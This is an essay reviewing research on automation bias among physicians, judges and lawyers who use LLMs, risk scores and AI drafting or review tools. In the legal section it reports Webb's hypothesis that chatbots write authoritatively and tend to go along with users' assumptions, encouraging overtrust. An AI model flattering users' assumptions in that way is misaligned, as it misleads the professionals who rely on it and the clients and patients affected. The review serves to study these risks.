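An LLM can give a fluent argument for a wrong diagnosis, which an alert cannot do. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of how doctors respond to an LLM's wrong suggestions. According to NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. One group received suggestions without errors, and the researchers planted clinically significant errors in the suggestions given to the other. MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, a registry entry for the trial, describes the planted errors as subtle but identifiable by trained doctors.

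About 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT. Even though they had taken the course, the group that received flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than the group that received correct advice. This difference combines the harm from the errors with the benefit of the correct advice, so it does not show how much the flawed advice lowered physicians' scores compared with working alone.

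*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a 2026 trial in which two groups of physicians, 72 in total, received the same advice, with errors planted in three of six cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and a numerical rating and traffic light for each recommendation. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The difference measures the effect of the warnings rather than of the wrong advice, but it suggests that physicians without the warnings lost marks on errors they could have caught. The ratings were averaged from three other LLMs, so an error that all three shared could still get a green light.

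Planted errors may differ from the ones LLMs make on their own. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) left an LLM's own mistakes in place. They had 46 physicians in dermatology answer 16 questions each, first alone and then after reading the LLM's answer and the sources it cited. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 of their own wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

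Physicians kept their correct answer in 31 of the 48 cases (about 65%) where they had been right and the LLM was wrong. They kept it in 23 of the 25 cases where they judged that none of the cited sources supported the LLM's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and physicians who already found the LLM's answer convincing may have been readier to see support for it. Still, the result counts against the idea that showing sources is enough to protect doctors from errors. *AI Consilium* (2026), which reviews earlier trials, describes a similar failure in an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, where biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' accuracy and visual explanations did not prevent the drop.

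### When the help outweighs the errors

Chanda's physicians were better off with the LLM despite its mistakes, and other trials had similar results. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists working with an LLM called AMIE made fewer errors overall, and evaluators preferred their assessments. The cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations, meaning invented content, in 6.5% of AMIE's responses. They often described these as mild, such as an assumption about the patient's sex, and AMIE corrected itself when they asked about them. The 6.5% includes only the hallucinations the cardiologists noticed, so we can infer little from it about how many they missed.

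Results for diagnosis are more mixed. *AI Consilium* summarises two trials. In the first, by Goh and colleagues, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning. In the later one, physicians with GPT-4 managed patients better but took longer. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, AI improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, whether it gave the first or the second opinion. A doctor who distrusted every recommendation would avoid the AI's errors but lose these gains.

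### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from researchers using different denominators. In Chanda's study, physicians abandoned a correct answer in 17 of the 48 cases (35%) where the LLM contradicted it with a wrong one. Dividing the same 17 errors by all 736 decisions, the method used in the pathology experiment, gives 2.3%. The 35% figure is a better guide to what happens when the AI is wrong, because the 2.3% figure also depends on how often the AI is wrong.

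Some errors are also harder to notice than others. An intensive care physician can recognise an absurd dose at a glance, but a wrong diagnosis or tumour percentage may look normal until she checks it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer more to AI output when it is harder to verify. It also describes an experiment with 223 healthcare professionals in which correct advice made accurate decisions far more likely, while incorrect advice made participants less accurate than they were without help.

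Experience usually helps protect doctors from wrong recommendations, but how much it helps varies widely. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older study by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with a suggested category that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. In Rosbach's experiment, more experienced pathologists also relied less on the AI. In the intensive care simulation, experience made no clear difference to whether doctors stopped unsafe advice, probably because the errors were so obvious and the juniors asked for help so often.

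Experts also handle wrong recommendations better than the public does. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia DBMI, describes a study of AI advice on skin conditions with nearly 800 participants. When the AI was wrong, LLM explanations lowered laypeople's accuracy by about 21%. Primary care physicians' accuracy held steady, while medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did. Novices have less knowledge to check an explanation against, so they may treat the explanation itself as evidence.

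Even the physicians in that study deferred more when they saw the AI's answer before forming their own. The intensive care, pathology and dermatology experiments all had doctors commit to an answer first, so they may underestimate how often doctors miss errors when the output is already on the screen, as it was when the sepsis alert fired during Hart's handover. Although they had answered first, the dermatologists still gave up about a third of their correct answers when the LLM contradicted them.

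### Sound medicine that ignores what the patient wants

All these experiments tested whether clinicians could spot a factual or clinical error, such as a dangerous dose, a wrong cell count or a mistaken diagnosis. A recommendation can be free of such errors and still be wrong for the patient. Suppose a woman with severe lung disease has said that she never wants to go on a ventilator again. Her breathing fails, and the system follows the guidelines and recommends ventilation. A doctor who checks the recommendation only against medical knowledge will find no error.

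None of these experiments measured how often clinicians notice that kind of problem, and their detection rates are a poor basis for guessing. In the intensive care simulation, physicians seem to have noticed the unsafe doses because they looked strange. Standard advice would not look strange. A cited guideline would support ventilation as treatment, so checking the source could reassure the doctor. Experience with lung disease would not tell the doctor what this woman wants either. The doctor would have to ask, find the patient's wishes in the notes or hear about them from a colleague, and then see that they conflict with the recommendation, which takes moral sensitivity as well as clinical skill.

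That colleague may well be a nurse, since patients often tell nurses such things. But these experiments mostly tested doctors, and the nurse in the intensive care simulation was a researcher following a script. *Why Nurses Intend to Override AI Alerts* surveyed 239 nurses, but only about their intentions. Researchers could test whether clinicians would notice the problem in the case of the woman with lung disease by putting her refusal in the notes, having the system recommend ventilation, and counting how many doctors and nurses object.

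## What do judges do with risk scores and AI drafts?

Judges who use risk assessment instruments have a problem like the doctor's in the ventilator case, because a score can predict reoffending well and still be a poor guide to what the defendant deserves. Studies of US courts show that judges often depart from these instruments. In one large city, most bail judges who departed from the instrument predicted misconduct less accurately than it would have. In Virginia, judges were lenient to young defendants with high scores, probably for a moral reason that the score leaves out.

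### How a record becomes a recommendation

*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) describes most risk assessment instruments as weighted checklists. Developers use old court and police records to find which facts about a defendant correlated with later arrests or convictions, and give each fact points. A defendant's score is the sum of those points. Cut-offs sort the scores into categories such as low, moderate and high risk, and a policy attaches a recommended action to some or all of them.

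*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) describes how risk scores were used in bail decisions in Kentucky between 2011 and 2013. After an arrest, a court employee answered a set of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the person had missed court before or had another case pending. The answers were converted to points, and a total of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. The employee then phoned a judge and reported the category but not the points. The judge decided within a few minutes, without seeing the defendant.

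Virginia uses a risk score at sentencing. The score's developers studied 1,500 people convicted of nonviolent felonies to find facts that predicted a new felony conviction within three years. The version introduced statewide in 2002 counted the type of offense, criminal record, age, gender, employment and marital status. The legislature wanted to keep a quarter of nonviolent offenders out of jail or prison to free beds for violent ones, so the state's sentencing commission set the cut-off to select the 25% with the lowest scores. For these defendants, the box labelled "Recommended for Alternative Punishment" is ticked on the judge's cover sheet. The score itself is on a later page and only ranks defendants against one another, so the judge never learns how likely a defendant is to reoffend. A legislature with more prison beds could have used the same scores to recommend leniency for fewer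 people.

Risk scores predict reoffending and missed court dates moderately well. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review the research on these instruments and report their accuracy as an AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen person who later reoffended or missed court had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. For six instruments used before trial, the studies found values from 0.64 to 0.73. Most such studies count new arrests or convictions, so they miss unreported crimes and partly reflect where the police are most active.

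Among Virginia defendants who avoided jail and prison, the 10% with the highest risk scores reoffended about 14 percentage points more often than the 10% with the lowest. But the score explained less than 2% of the variation in who reoffended, so it leaves much unknown about any one defendant.

According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, a risk instrument uses only recorded facts, while a judge may also notice things that nobody recorded, such as remorse or a gang tattoo. But she can be swayed by things that predict very little, such as the defendant's manner or her own tiredness. Once she has a prediction, she still has to decide what to do about it. At bail, the law in some places lets her consider only the risk that the defendant will miss court or commit a crime before trial. At sentencing, she also has to consider how much punishment the defendant deserves and whether it will deter others,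 and the risk score measures neither.

### Leniency to young defendants in Virginia

Stevenson and Doleac tested whether Virginia's tool affected sentences by comparing defendants who scored just below the cut-off with very similar defendants who scored just above it. Those just below, who were recommended for leniency, were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Still, fewer than half of the defendants recommended for an alternative punishment received one.

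Stevenson and Doleac then compared how leniently judges treated defendants with the same score and the same recommended sentence under the state's guidelines. Those under 23 were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely than older ones to receive an alternative punishment. The gap held for both low scorers, 44% of whom received one, and high scorers, 16% of whom did.

Young defendants were still worse off after the tool's introduction. Their chance of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants, and their sentences became about 12% longer. Judges prevented most of the potential increase by overriding the tool. In a simulation where they always followed it, young defendants' chance of incarceration rose by 15 points relative to older defendants, and their sentences became about 50% longer.

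The tool did not reduce incarceration for nonviolent offenses. Sentences fell for low scorers and rose for high scorers, which left the total about the same. There was also no reliable evidence that reoffending fell. Stevenson and Doleac think leniency to the young is part of the reason, because age is one of the best predictors of crime, and a court reluctant to jail young people loses much of the tool's potential benefit. Judges also used the tool less over time. The share of low-risk defendants who received an alternative punishment fell from 45–50% in the early years to 35–40% later.

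The study measures what judges and prosecutors decided together. Most felony convictions in Virginia come from guilty pleas, and prosecutors often negotiate the sentence, knowing roughly what the judge will accept.

Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* describes a more favourable study of Virginia by Yi-Jen Ho, a professor of management science. The study covered more than 50,000 convictions for drug crimes, fraud and larceny. The tool's recommendation made low-risk offenders 16% more likely to avoid incarceration for drug crimes, 11% for fraud and 6% for larceny. This is consistent with Stevenson and Doleac, who also found that the recommendation helped those who received it. They found no overall change when they included high scorers, whose sentences rose.

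The two studies are harder to reconcile on reoffending. Ho found that about 14% of offenders reoffended when the judge followed a recommendation for an alternative punishment, compared with 25.71% when the judge incarcerated them. He concludes that following the tool reduces reoffending. But the judges chose whom to incarcerate. If they chose people who seemed more dangerous, and were often right, those people would have reoffended more under either sentence. Stevenson and Doleac largely avoid this problem by comparing defendants near the cut-off, and their result points the other way. Defendants just above the cut-off, who were more likely to be incarcerated, were 8 percentage points less likely to face a new felony charge within three years.

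### A 19-year-old with a high score

Sawyer (2018), in *Breaking open the “black box”*, asks the reader to imagine sentencing a 19-year-old woman whose friends drew her into stealing a car one night, and then learning that an instrument has rated her "high risk". Suppose the case is in Virginia, the guidelines recommend several months in jail, and the box for alternative punishment is unchecked. The judge can still give her probation, but has to write down the reason for departing from the guidelines.

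Suppose that 10 of every 100 defendants like her would commit a new felony during the months the jail sentence would cover. Among 40-year-olds with the same record and offense, 5 of every 100 would. A judge whose only aim is to prevent crime by jailing the people most likely to commit it would be making a mistake if he jailed the 40-year-olds and released the 19-year-olds, because he would fill the same number of beds and allow twice as many new felonies.

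The answer may change if he also cares about blame. US law often punishes young people less because they are more impulsive and more easily influenced by their peers. Stevenson and Slobogin (2018), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments and the Double-Edged Sword of Youth*, point out that the same traits make them more likely to offend again. The woman's readiness to go along with her friends is a reason both to expect more trouble and to think she deserves less punishment for this theft.

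A simple formula makes the disagreement easier to see. Let *R* be the defendant's risk and *B* her blame, and suppose that the sentence should rise with

*aR* + *bB*,

where *a* is the weight the judge gives to preventing crime and *b* the weight he gives to blame. If being 19 raises her risk by *r* and lowers her blame by *k*, her age calls for a shorter sentence whenever

*b* × *k* > *a* × *r*.

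Court records can help estimate *r*. The other three quantities are moral judgements, and sentencing law leaves much of the weighing to the judge. Where the law requires judges to consider risk alone, *b* is zero, and her age can no longer justify leniency in this way.

Youth doesn't always reduce blame. If the woman planned the theft and recruited the others, *k* is small and the judge has little reason to depart from the guidelines. Courts also treat youth inconsistently. Stevenson and Slobogin cite an analysis of about 60 studies, of which 57% found longer sentences for younger offenders and 40% found shorter ones.

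To do this weighing, the judge has to know how much of the score comes from her age. In COMPAS, a widely used commercial instrument, age alone explained almost 60% of the variation in the score for violent reoffending, more than criminal history, gender or race did. A judge who sees only the words "high risk" may well take them as a sign of bad character. He would then be blaming her more for being young, which is hard to defend on any theory of punishment. He can avoid this by asking which facts raised the score. If it was mostly her age, he knows her youth has already counted against her and can decide how much it should count in her favour. If it was a run of earlier convictions, the argument for leniency is weaker.

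### Telling a value judgement from a bias

Judges may be lenient to young defendants because of a value judgement, or because they underestimate how often young people reoffend. Researchers have found several ways to tell these explanations apart, though none works perfectly.

Stevenson and Doleac checked whether judges were overriding the risk score because they knew something about risk that it had missed. They built a second score using machine learning and more detailed criminal histories. If judges were correcting the official score, their overrides should have followed the second one, but they did not. The overrides did follow age, and courts have a long tradition of leniency to the young, so a value judgement is the better explanation. In the published version of the paper, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) also take the systematic pattern of overrides to suggest that judges had other aims.

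The same method gives a more troubling result for race. Among defendants with high scores, Black defendants were about three percentage points less likely to receive an alternative punishment than white defendants with similar scores and recommended sentences. Details missing from the data might explain some of this gap. But no legitimate aim of sentencing supports harsher treatment by race, so bias is a much more plausible explanation than it is for age. Ho also found that judges were less willing to give Black defendants an alternative to jail, but he found this among low-risk defendants, where Stevenson and Doleac found no significant difference. This makes it less clear which scores the gap affects.

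An experiment can rule out missing details, because the researchers decide what the judges see. Stevenson and Doleac cite one by Skeem and colleagues, who gave practising judges descriptions of invented defendants. Seeing risk information increased the disparities between poorer and richer defendants in the judges' sentences, possibly because it brought negative stereotypes about poor people to mind. Poverty is arguably a reason for leniency, because it could lessen blame. Judges in the Virginia records seemed to treat it that way, since unemployed defendants were more likely to receive leniency than employed ones with the same score. The results may differ partly because the judges in the experiment only said what they would do, without a real defendant or a prosecutor in the room.

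Another approach is to study a decision where the law allows only one aim, as *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) does with bail in a large mid-Atlantic city. Judges there have to release most defendants while minimising misconduct, which means missing court or being arrested for a new crime. They may not consider anything unrelated to that risk. An algorithm recommends release or detention, and the judges often override it.

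A judge who releases very few people will see little misconduct even if she predicts badly. To separate skill from strictness, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of every 100 defendants, and 16 of those 80 commit misconduct, a rate of 20%. If the algorithm had released the 80 with the lowest risk scores and only 14 had committed misconduct, or 17.5%, then the judge's overrides made her predictions worse. Her views on how many people to release cannot explain the difference, because she and the algorithm both release 80.

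But nobody can observe what the detained defendants would have done if released. The city assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants. The researchers could therefore estimate how the detained defendants would have behaved by comparing misconduct rates among those released by lenient judges and those released by strict ones.

On average, overriding raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of all the judges did no better than if they had overridden at random. The study included only 62 judges, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, so the group that beat the algorithm was very small.

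The more and less skilled judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and for defendants who looked similar on paper, but they differed in how they used information the algorithm did not have. Less skilled judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little to aggravating factors, which predict more. They also overreacted after hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, detaining more low-risk defendants in other cases without any detectable improvement in accuracy. In a survey, they ranked demographic factors such as race as more important than the more skilled judges did, while the more skilled judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and what the defendant could afford to pay. The more skilled judges were also much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

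The 90% were unlikely to be pursuing some value that the researchers left out, though the evidence can't rule out every such value. The results were similar when the researchers counted only violent crimes or only missed court dates, and when they looked separately at defendants of different races and ages. The figure also describes each judge's overrides taken together, so a judge who usually predicts badly can still be right about a particular defendant.

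These tests cannot establish whether a value is good. They can show that judges are lenient to young people on purpose, but deciding whether a 19-year-old deserves that leniency requires moral argument.

### A recommendation as cover against blame

A judge's concern for her own reputation may also affect whether she overrides a risk score. If she releases someone who commits a violent crime, the public can see her mistake, whereas nobody will ever know that a person she detained would have caused no trouble. Judges in Virginia told Stevenson and Doleac in interviews that the first kind of error hurts them more.

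Kentucky provided an unusually clean test of this. Judges there could already hear each defendant's risk category before a new law took effect in June 2011. The law kept the same method of calculating risk but added a recommendation that judges not require money bail from low- or moderate-risk defendants. To override it, a judge only had to give a short reason over the phone, such as "flight risk". The law made no recommendation for high-risk defendants.

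Albright compared the two groups before and after the law, using about 131,000 cases. Release without money bail rose by 15 percentage points, from 31%, for low- and moderate-risk defendants, with no similar rise for high-risk defendants. Since the predictions hadn't changed, the judges must have been responding to something other than the predictions.

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation shifted some of the blame to the legislature. In her model, each choice has an expected cost to the judge. Let *p* be the chance of misconduct if she releases the defendant without money bail, and *m* the damage to her reputation if it happens. Let *q* be the chance that money bail keeps the defendant in jail, and *d* what that costs her. She releases the defendant without money bail when

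*p* × *m* < *q* × *d*.

Suppose *p* is 0.25, *m* is 10, *q* is 0.5 and *d* is 4. The expected harm to the judge is 2.5 if she releases the defendant and 2 if she requires money bail, so she requires money. If a recommendation lets her say that she followed the law's advice, *m* might fall to 6. The expected harm to her from release is then 1.5, so she chooses release, even though the defendant's risk hasn't changed. The formula resembles the one for setting an alert threshold, except that it counts harms to the judge.

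The study gives good evidence that a recommendation can change decisions without changing predictions. It gives weaker evidence that judges followed the recommendation because it gave them cover. They may have thought they should respect the legislature's wishes, or preferred not to explain themselves on every call. The law also required judges to consider the risk category, which some had probably been ignoring. Albright estimated that judges had considered it in about 81% of cases before the law. Adjusting for this reduced the effect for defendants close to the cut-off from 7.6 percentage points to 6.2.

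Virginia's separate tool for sex offenses provides some indirect support for the idea that risk scores give judges cover for lenient sentences. The tool could only make sentencing recommendations harsher, by raising the top of the range for people with higher scores, yet sentences for rape fell overall after the state introduced it. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that judges could point to a low score if a lenient sentence went badly. They mention Aaron Persky, a judge whom voters recalled after he gave a Stanford student a light sentence. They think a low risk score would almost certainly have been part of his defence, even if it had not saved him.

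A recommendation can protect a judge from blame, which makes some right decisions easier. A judge who believes a defendant should go home, but requires money bail because she fears the headlines, has failed at moral motivation. If the recommendation is for release, she needs less courage to do what she already thinks is right. But a recommendation for detention is harder to override, because she can be blamed for going against it. Albright cites the Milwaukee district attorney, who faced calls for his removal after his office sought low bail for a man who went on to kill six people. Critics complained that the bail was inconsistent with the man's risk assessment.

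Black defendants in Kentucky gained less from the recommendation than white defendants with the same scores, mainly because judges in areas with more Black defendants were less likely to follow it. Albright suggests that these judges may have expected the recommendation to give them less political protection.

### How much the scores change overall

Many judges make little use of the scores. In a survey of Virginia judges cited by Stevenson and Doleac, only half always or almost always considered the tool's results, and 38% relied mainly on their own experience. One judge explained, "I also don't go to psychics." Pruss conducted 23 interviews in Pennsylvania and found that judges there ignored their sentencing tool. Albright cites her work as evidence that people use algorithms differently from how they are expected to.

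Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Their best evidence is the first randomised trial in real courts, which covered 1,891 cases. Judges who saw the Public Safety Assessment, a common pretrial instrument, followed it 70% of the time, but their errors in predicting reoffending did not differ significantly from those of judges who decided without it. An earlier review of 22 observational studies found small drops in incarceration and reoffending, but more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias.

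This is far from what simulations had suggested. In one, Kleinberg and colleagues found that letting a machine learning algorithm make bail decisions could have cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people. In actual courts, judges keep the final decision, and most of the instruments they use are much simpler. Some of those instruments may also predict worse than the judges do. Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed the randomised trial and found that the Public Safety Assessment would have been needlessly harsh, with more false alarms than judges produced on their own. The finding that most overrides are less accurate than the algorithm comes from one city and one algorithm, so judges elsewhere cannot assume that it applies to them.

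"At most modest" may also be too strong a summary. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi did not include the Kentucky study, in which lenient bail rose by about half. That effect came from a recommendation backed by law, while several of the other studies tested scores that judges could more easily ignore. They also see no evidence that judges rely on the instruments too much, and note that use in Virginia declined over the years. This is reassuring about automation bias in sentencing, but it is weaker evidence about bail decisions made in a few minutes over the phone, when a judge has little besides the risk category to go on.

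### AI drafts in chambers

The Council on Criminal Justice's *AI Taxonomy* (2026) describes judges as cautiously engaging with AI in selected parts of their work. This fits the survey of federal judges by Jaitley and colleagues, in which only a minority used AI regularly.

Even occasional use of AI can lead to errors in court orders. In 2025 two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew orders containing errors from AI tools their staff had used. Lawyers can catch an invented quotation by looking it up. They may find it harder to notice that an AI-drafted order leaves out the defendant's best argument if the cases it cites are real, because the order looks complete.

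A draft also affects a judge's reasoning differently from a score. A score of "high risk" leaves the decision to the judge, so the judge in the car theft case can accept the prediction and still give probation because the defendant is 19. A draft order already includes a decision and the reasons for it. If the draft discusses her age only as a risk factor, the judge has to notice that it omits whether her age lessens her blame, and then write that part himself.

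Nobody has measured how often judges notice such omissions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain that research has concentrated on risk scores because a missed court date is a clear outcome to check a prediction against, while the legal correctness of an opinion is much harder to measure. A study of AI drafts like the one on bail overrides would need some agreed standard for a good order. LLMs could also make risk predictions themselves, from clinical reports and other free text that a checklist can't use. A judge would then find it much harder to learn how much a defendant's age had raised the score.

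The Code of Virginia's *Use of artificial intelligence-based tool* covers any machine-based system that analyses data and generates recommendations or predictions. This includes risk scores and seems broad enough to include an LLM that suggests a sentence. The law requires the judge or other responsible official to make all decisions about detention, sentencing, probation and parole. It dates from 2025 and also bars any such decision made without human involvement, according to Counsel Stack's *Virginia § 19.2-11.14* (2025). Defendants can challenge the use of a tool's output in any way the law already permits. The law does not specify how closely a judge must check that output, so a judge who quickly reads and adopts a recommendation could plausibly claim to have complied.

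## How does AI affect a lawyer's moral judgement?

Before a judge sees a case, lawyers decide what to ask for, which arguments to make and which documents to hand over. Many now make these decisions with an AI draft or an AI document review in front of them. Some legal scholars argue that this could weaken lawyers' moral judgement, and there are also arguments that it could help, but there is almost no direct evidence either way. In the field experiment that comes closest to testing this, public defenders received software that predicted defendants' sentences but hardly used it. Courts and bar associations have been much clearer that lawyers are responsible for any filing they sign, even if software wrote it.

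### Four decisions in one case

Suppose a warehouse worker sues her former employer for unpaid overtime. The company owes her the money, but she filed two days after the legal deadline. The company's lawyer asks an LLM to draft a response and gets a competent motion to dismiss the claim as late.

He has to decide what to tell the company. He could report only that the motion will probably succeed, or he could add that the company does owe the money and that keeping it because of a two-day delay would be unfair. The American Bar Association (ABA) Model Rules of Professional Conduct, on which most US states base their own rules, allow a lawyer to raise moral as well as legal considerations when advising a client.

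If the company wants to go ahead, the lawyer has to decide whether to press a harsh but lawful argument. Deadlines protect defendants from old claims that are hard to answer, and clients are entitled to a lawyer who does not put his own sense of fairness ahead of their legal rights. He could still urge the company to settle. A lawyer who asks an LLM only for the strongest response probably won't get a draft that mentions settling.

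He also owes candour to the court. Suppose a binding precedent allows late claims when the employer misled the worker about the deadline, and the draft leaves it out. Under the Model Rules, he must disclose a controlling precedent if he knows it is directly against his client and the other side has not cited it. If he had done the research himself, he might have found the precedent and faced that duty. If he relies on the draft, he may never learn about it, although his duty of competence still requires adequate research.

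Finally, the company's lawyer may have to refuse an instruction. The worker's lawyer has asked for all messages about the deadline, and the company finds an internal email admitting that a manager gave the worker the wrong date. An AI review tool has marked the email as privileged, meaning the company may withhold it as a confidential communication with a lawyer. It was apparently marked only because a lawyer was copied in, which does not by itself make an email privileged. The manager tells the company's lawyer to leave the label alone. The lawyer has to refuse if he concludes that there is no proper basis for withholding the email, but he can use the label as an excuse not to check.

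### Delacroix on the vulnerable client

Richard and Daniel Susskind argue in *The Future of the Professions* that people mainly need reliable outcomes from professionals, and that society should use machines if they can provide good legal help to more people at lower cost. The Susskinds accept that professional work might lose some of its moral character, but they think the benefits justify this loss.

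Delacroix (2018), in *Computer systems fit for the legal profession?*, replies that this misses what is distinctive about a lawyer's duty. A climber may depend on a mountain guide for her life. Someone accused of murder is vulnerable in a further way, because other people are deciding who she is and she may struggle to have any say in it. Divorce or sudden poverty can have a similar effect. A lawyer who treats such a client as a file or a child makes this vulnerability worse, even if he wins her case. Delacroix concludes that the lawyer's special responsibility rests on moral equality, the idea that people have equal worth whatever their traits or status.

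If Delacroix is right, better and cheaper services are not enough to justify replacing lawyers. When clients are vulnerable in this way, the default should be tools that help lawyers meet their responsibility. She has little objection to automating disputes over parking fines. She also sees value in an app that tells dismissed workers about their right to severance pay, but thinks it should direct them to human advisers, because losing a job can cause problems that a severance calculation doesn't address.

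Delacroix explains what lawyers owe their clients better than she shows that clients get it. She acknowledges that the professions often fall short, and she does not try to prove her premise that moral equality is at stake. Someone who cannot afford a lawyer is also choosing between an app and no help at all. Delacroix answers that society can have both access and moral character if the tools are well designed, but this depends on whether anyone can build such tools and get lawyers to use them.

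### How good tools could still weaken judgement

*Generative Artificial Intelligence in Legal Practice* (Webb, 2026) examines how technology affects practical wisdom, the ability to see what matters in a situation, weigh it and act for the right reasons. Using a distinction from the philosopher Zelny, Webb writes that technology can displace practical wisdom by taking people out of situations that need it, or diminish it by leaving them there with less to decide. Technology can also augment people's judgement or create new situations that call for it, such as having to decide whether to use AI.

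In Webb's example of document review, a tool that flags possibly privileged documents for a lawyer to read may make him more careful. If it recommends whether to claim privilege, it takes over part of a decision that mixes law, strategy and ethics. In the overtime case, the same label could have either effect, depending on whether the lawyer opens the email.

He thinks the greatest risk is in work of moderate difficulty, where firms have strong financial reasons to automate and it is unclear which tasks are routine and which need judgement. But he doubts that routine work is morally empty. Junior lawyers do much of it, and they may learn from it how to recognise an ethical problem. AI can also help a junior lawyer produce polished work that hides how little she understood.

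Webb suggests that the design of chatbots encourages users to trust them too much. Chatbots greet users by name, write in an authoritative tone and tend to go along with users' assumptions. He presents this as a hypothesis that needs testing. Delacroix adds a reason why automation bias could be particularly tempting in law. Lawyers often have to choose between interpretations that depend on values, unlike pilots, whose decision aids work with well-defined options. Responsibility for that choice is uncomfortable, so lawyers may be glad to "pass the moral buck" to a system that seems certain.

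Webb's case rests partly on AI's limitations, and some of that evidence is old. He cites 2024 tests in which specialised legal tools had error rates of roughly 17% to 34%, and newer tools may well do better. But the worry about lawyers' judgement does not depend on frequent errors, because a more reliable tool gives lawyers less reason to check it and could make the problem worse. Whether they actually lose judgement is, as Webb says, an empirical question. He also recognises that refusing to use AI could be a form of incompetence if lawyers with it become demonstrably better than lawyers without it.

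### More time for clients, and better questions

The case for AI is strongest where lawyers have too many clients. A public defender who spends her day reading records may have only a few minutes to ask a client what he wants. If AI finds the relevant pages, she can spend longer with him, which is what Delacroix wants. This works only if her office doesn't fill the saved time with more cases.

Public defenders have been slow to get these benefits. Cheong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?*, interviewed 14 practitioners across the United States and found that cost, restrictive office norms, confidentiality risks and poor tools limited adoption. Tech Policy Press' *Why Public Defense Should Incorporate AI Carefully* describes a more modest use, a search tool at New Jersey's public defender office that lets any employee ask a legal question and draw on the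 office's collective knowledge. The tool's builders wrote the article, so it is not an independent evaluation.

AI might also prompt a lawyer to think about something he would have missed. Delacroix suggests tools that draw attention to people outside the immediate question, such as a client's vulnerable relative or a community affected by a merger. In *Taking Turing by surprise?*, Delacroix (2018) argues that decision support should regularly jolt its users out of "moral torpor". Before drafting the motion in the overtime case, such a tool might prompt the lawyer to consider whether the company owes the money and whether anyone told the worker the wrong date.

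This is promising but largely untested. Landes and colleagues found that an LLM's moral advice persuaded members of the public even when it came without reasons, so a tool that asks questions seems safer than one that recommends an answer. Even good questions could lose their effect if they appeared on every document, because lawyers would probably learn to click past them, as nurses do with alerts.

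### Software that public defenders hardly used

Abrams, Collopy and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Adopting Predictive Algorithms*, gave public defenders software that predicted sentences, to test whether it changed their clients' sentences. The defenders had expressed strong interest beforehand, and the algorithm was more accurate than they were in a prediction quiz. But they used the software so little that the researchers could not evaluate its effect on sentencing.

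In *Better Bargaining*, Zhao describes what appears to be a pilot of this experiment in the Las Vegas public defender's office. For a year, the researchers made predictions available for randomly assigned attorneys and cases. The software compared each defendant with similar past cases, using the offense, criminal history, age and judge, to predict the chance of incarceration and the length of the sentence. Attorneys had to log in to a separate website to see the predictions while negotiating a plea, which alone could have put off a busy attorney.

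Abrams and colleagues identified three broader obstacles. Attorneys were reluctant to change how they worked for a benefit they doubted. Some distrusted an algorithm that lacked information they had, even if it predicted better than they did. Ethical questions about the algorithm's design also reduced trust. Distrusting a more accurate algorithm looks like algorithm aversion, but an attorney who objects to its design on ethical grounds may be exercising moral judgement.

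Simple Justice's *Would You Be A Tool To Validate A Tool?* (2016) published a recruitment email, apparently for an early version of the project, that shows what such an objection might be. The researchers suggested that the tool could help inexperienced defenders assess an offer and help a defender show "a skeptical client that they are getting a good deal". Suppose a prosecutor offers 18 months and the software predicts 24. The client ought to know this, but she may say she is innocent, or fear losing custody of her children if she is convicted. Under the Model Rules, she decides whether to plead guilty, and a lawyer who uses the number to wear her down takes part of that decision away from her.

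The prediction also reflects the plea bargains similar defendants received, which may have been too harsh. If every defender treats the prediction as fair, harsh bargains become the basis for later ones. Delacroix similarly argues that software that predicts court rulings may lead lawyers to stop bringing cases with a low chance of success, even though a series of losing cases sometimes leads courts to change the law. A public defender writing on publicdefenders.us declined to help researchers build a similar plea tool, despite admiring their earlier work and accepting that they did not mean to replace lawyers' judgement.

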